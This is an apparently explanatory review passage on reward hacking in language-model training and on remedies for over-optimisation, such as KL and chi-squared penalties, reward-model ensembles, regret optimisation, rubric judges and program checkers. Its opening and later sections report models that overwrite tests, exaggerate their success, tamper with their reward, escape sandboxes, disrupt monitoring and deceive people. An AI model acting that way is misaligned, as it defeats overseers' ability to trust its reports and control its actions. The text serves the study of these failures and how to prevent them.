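A habit like mentioning goblins does little harm. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the model was safe.

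In a related experiment described in August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (tasks together with the programs that score them) in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted computer system, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model from before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

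The comparison with the earlier version makes this stronger evidence of cause than most post-mortems provide. But Anthropic deliberately chose the worst environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. In an April review, Anthropic had flagged just over a tenth of the environments it was using for problems of all kinds, including broken tasks. Because a program scores many such tasks, the environments' faults also differ from those of a reward model that misjudges people's preferences.

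One possible link between small cheats and larger ones is that models learn to aim for a high score from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the user or developer preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences.

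If the first copy uses a style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the effect of the grader's preference is 50 percentage points. This gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the models' responses to users and developers changed much less. In a separate test, whether the late version would break a promise also depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results show how reinforcement learning changed a model in development, not how the released o3 behaves.

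This kind of behaviour also occurs in ordinary work. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Such surveys show how common the behaviour is but can't separate the effect of reward from the effects of the rest of training. Their results also conflict on whether more capable models cheat more.

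### When the reward may not be the cause

Text about cheating can affect how much a model cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but contained no examples of it. Depending on the documents, the models then hacked rewards more or less often. The results, which the researchers call preliminary, imply that two models trained on identical rewards could behave differently because they were trained on different documents.

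A model can also learn the wrong pattern without reinforcement learning. Rogero mentions a system trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training after several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence that training did not reward it. Flawed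 environments may still have encouraged the recklessness, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The prompt probably contributed too, because it stated that the model had no internet access when a configuration error had left it connected.

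## Which remedies for over-optimisation work, and how far?

A remedy can raise the peak of the gold reward, which gives developers a better policy, or it can delay or soften the fall that follows. Delaying or softening the fall is useful mainly because developers can't see the gold reward during training, so they can't simply stop at the peak.

### Optimising less

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same for every strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between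 proxy and gold. The researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

On the illustrative curve for reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, a penalty that holds the policy at a KL divergence of 4 gives a gold reward of 0.85. The gold reward peaks at 1.01 when the divergence is 16 and falls to 0.64 when it is 64. No penalty can give more than 1.01, and the developer has to find the right strength without seeing the curve.

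Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. Later experiments suggest that the penalty works but limits the policy's performance when used alone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2 to eliminate the fall with a single reward model, which made the policy significantly worse than it could have been. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. They trained a separate policy for each penalty strength until it had roughly stopped improving, and found that the penalty and better reward models complement each other.

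A different penalty might be better at telling good movement from bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), in which Laidlaw and colleagues set out their definition of hackability, uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

The χ² divergence divides by π₀(y), so it heavily penalises favouring answers that the starting policy almost never gave. In Gans's example with three answers, putting all the probability on the bad third answer gives a KL divergence of 3.9, compared with 0.71 for the good first answer. The χ² divergences are 49 and 1.04. The penalty for the bad answer is therefore 47 times the penalty for the good one under χ², but only about 5 times under KL.

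The χ² divergence also gives a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and let r be the correlation between them under that policy. The proxy is then r times the gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover error that is uncorrelated with it. By a standard inequality, no policy can raise the average of that error by more than √χ². Therefore

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

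In Gans's example, r is 0.88. If the policy moves entirely to the first answer, the formula guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.085, and the actual rise is 0.157. If the policy moves to the third answer instead, the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

This penalty also stops a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in the reward model, which the KL penalty does not. If the original model gives an answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts and the trained policy gives it once in 100,000, the KL divergence is only 0.0003, but the χ² divergence is about 100 million.

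The χ² penalty is just as harsh on rare answers that are excellent. If the starting policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that writes it every time has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the starting policy and a χ² divergence of about a million. The χ² penalty is therefore poorly suited to developers who want reinforcement learning to bring out rare successes.

### Making the score more cautious

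An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

Suppose the five models score one answer at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another 2.8. The first answer has the higher average, 3.0, because one model gave it a 7. If answers are ranked by their lowest score, the second ranks higher, with 2.8 against 2. It also ranks higher under the disagreement penalty. The variance of the first answer's scores is 4, and subtracting half of that from the average leaves 1, while the second answer's scores don't vary, so it stays at 2.8.

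The policy in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, gold reward did not fall when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It still fell with the plain average when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy labels.

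Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious scores alone reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model had needed a penalty twenty times as strong.

These experiments favoured ensembles because all the labels came from one gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human comparisons and looked more closely at where reward models disagree. They pretrained five language models of each size, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

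The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run shared more mistakes and tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest. An ensemble drawn from five pretraining runs therefore worked better than one drawn from a single run, and both worked better than a single reward model. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times to score answers.

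Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. No member of the ensemble gave these outputs lower scores for these faults, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. If each model has an independent error with variance 1 and all share another error with variance 0.5, the total variance is 1.5 for one model and 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7 for the average of five. It never drops below 0.5, however many models the developer adds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average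 reward, including any bias they share.

Ensembles that use less compute may share even more mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three separate final layers, which reached about the same gold reward as three full models. But all three scores depend on the same earlier layers, and the gold standard was again a larger reward model.

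Another approach is to allow for every error of a plausible size, including errors that no ensemble reveals. Standard robust optimisation does this by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case reward, whereas *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimises worst-case regret. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of what the best policy would earn under the true rewards.

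Suppose a reward model scores two answers at 1 and 0.5, with a total error of up to 1. The policy that maximises the worst-case reward gives each answer half the time. Spreading the probability this way limits the damage from any single wrong score, but it ignores which answer scored higher. The policy that minimises the worst-case regret gives the first answer 75 per cent of the time, which hedges against error but still uses the ranking.

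The three researchers tested both versions and several other remedies on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. None of the runs had an explicit KL penalty. A separate reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy and averaged over five runs. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

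| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no remedy | 1.27 |
| Proximal policy optimisation, no remedy | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Staying close to the reward model's training data | 0.96 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Filtering irrelevant features out of the reward model | 0.87 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Most of the remedies lowered the peak gold reward. This need not contradict Coste and colleagues, who compared gold rewards at the end of optimisation, when the reward from using a single reward model had already passed its peak. An ensemble can score higher at that point just by preventing the fall. The regret-based method raised the peak by 13 per cent over GRPO, but the researchers had used a stronger reward model to set its allowance for error and tune its other settings. The experiment was also small, and its gold standard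 was again a model.

A reward model can also be trained to rely on fewer features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many factors that can never be negative. Each factor has a weight that applies to all answers, and training pushes most of the weights towards zero. The method is Bayesian because it represents the factors and weights as probability distributions. It is meant to isolate a feature such as length in its own factor and push that factor's weight towards zero.

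They tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. In a best-of-n test, selecting answers with the ordinary model led to over-optimisation, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward.

The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy's in 51 per cent of judgements and the starting model's in 31 per cent, with ties in the rest. This doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian method, because the starting model had received no further training. The paper reports an average gain of 12.2 points over the starting model on eight standard tests, but the average calculated from its individual scores is only 7.5. Nearly all of that gain came from two tests,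 TriviaQA and RACE, while scores on three others fell slightly. A second policy lost 12 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

### Keeping the score up to date

As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Developers can respond by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, training a new reward model and continuing to train the policy with it.

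Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

so repeated feedback adds b × d × ln k to the gold reward. In the example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, splitting the peak distance of 4.06 into four rounds raises the gold reward from 1.01 to 2.42. By the same formula, the peak itself moves to k times the distance and becomes k times as high.

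That can't continue indefinitely. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, although a policy that has already improved may have less left to gain. It also assumes the distances of the rounds add up. The law fails for very short distances, so it can't describe very many rounds. Gao and colleagues present the formula as a prediction for others to test.

The prediction also does not account for errors that new comparisons reproduce. If labellers like flattery in the first round, they will probably still like it in the fourth. But collecting fresh comparisons in later rounds has an advantage over collecting more at the start, because people can judge the new kinds of answer the policy has begun to write. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of comparisons does not cover this case.

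New human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers update the reward model without it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. After each policy update, they retrain a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred.

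The method improved results on AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares answers to a fixed set of prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.4 per cent with a fixed reward model to 34.5 per cent. Retraining only the reward model's last layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0 per cent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4 per cent, so the hidden states did contain useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a separate preference test also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. The method required little extra computation.

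However, the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model already overrates long answers, it may label the longest one as the preferred example for its next update. The rise in accuracy suggests that this problem did not dominate here. The policies also moved further from their starting point than policies trained with a fixed reward model, and still did better. But Huang and colleagues did not plot a gold reward against distance from the starting point, so their experiments don't show where the gold reward peaks or whether the method moves that peak.

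### Checks that a program can run

Developers can replace a model of human preferences with a direct check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. These checks don't reward length or flattery. But Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, argue that such a check is still a proxy because it covers only part of what the developer wants. If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a careful solution.

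A program used as a checker may also check the wrong thing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the examples of a checker that runs only the tests the model can see and one that accepts printed output as evidence that the code works. Either could reward code that doesn't do what it should. The paper proposes fuzzing the checker before training, which means giving it many unusual or faulty answers to find which ones it wrongly accepts.

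In coding tasks, models have overwritten the tests, altered the scoring function and ended programs early to get a pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists these cases and adds a subtler one from reasoning tasks, where a model passes the check without doing the intended reasoning. For instance, a model asked to find a general rule behind some labelled examples might pass a weak check by listing the examples instead. A November 2025 study by Anthropic linked cheating in training to wider misbehaviour.

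Verma's book deals only with rewards computed by programs, but it mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward has parts besides correctness, Verma suggests making those parts depend on whether the answer is correct, so that a model can't earn points for good behaviour when its answer is wrong.

Measuring how often models exploit a flawed check is hard because someone first has to notice the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known flaws in 21 text-based games, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Exploit rates varied widely between models and between flaws, and a model's behaviour with one flaw did not predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at winning often without cheating while exploiting few flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends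 the method to 89 realistic coding tasks. Both benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show how much of the behaviour a particular reward caused.

### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. A medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis and 3 for saying when to seek urgent care. An answer that names the diagnosis but doesn't say when to seek urgent care would score 5/8.

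A rubric makes the standard visible, unlike a reward model's single number. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics withstand optimisation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three newer models, not used in training, checked the results.

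At regular intervals, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the policy had learned from the weak judge was how to exploit that judge's mistakes. Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

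Judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or discussed the right topic without making the right claim. Each kind of mistake made up about a third of the cases. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in almost the same proportions.

On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The better judge therefore raised the peak and delayed any decline.

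The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Changes in the drop closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and in every run the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's scores kept rising until training ended or very nearly so. The signal could make early stopping more practical, though 100 steps is a wide margin when the peak comes after 200 steps.

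A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On 85.8 per cent of prompts, the panel preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

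The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call the evidence correlational because they did not train a policy on rewritten rubrics. They also ran each set-up only once, and the panel may share some of the judges' blind spots.

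Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy never faces exactly the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training begins.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases, so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit them and test ways of detecting it.

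Repairing a rubric can supply a missing criterion, which dropping criteria at random cannot do. But this works only if someone anticipates what the policy will do, or watches its answers and revises the rubric during training. Rubrics then need the same kind of updating as reward models.

### Choosing between them

The remedies differ in the resources they require and in how strong the evidence is that they produce a better policy rather than only delay its decline.

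| Remedy | Main extra cost | Usable without a checkable answer? | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Very little | Yes | None in the main test |
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Yes | Lower in the one direct comparison |
| Worst-case regret | Little computation, but a stronger standard for tuning | Yes | 13% higher in one small test |
| Repeated human feedback | New comparisons every round | Yes | Higher in theory |
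| Adaptive reward model | Little computation | Yes | Not measured |
| Rubric with a stronger judge | Writing rubrics and running a larger judge | Yes | Higher on HealthBench than with a weak judge |
| Check by a program | Building and testing the checker | No | Depends on what the check leaves out |

A developer with little money would probably start with a small KL penalty and a conservative ensemble of reward models, because the two worked better together than either did alone. For tasks with a checkable answer, it makes sense to put the effort into the checker, because a flaw found before training is much easier to fix than one the policy has already learned to exploit.

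Over-optimisation is harder to remedy on open-ended tasks. The remedies most likely to raise peak quality on these tasks add new information about what people want, through fresh comparisons or a better standard for judging. Penalties and ensembles only change how heavily training relies on the information already collected. This can help when the reward model's errors are random, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the labellers, the reward models and the judges all share.
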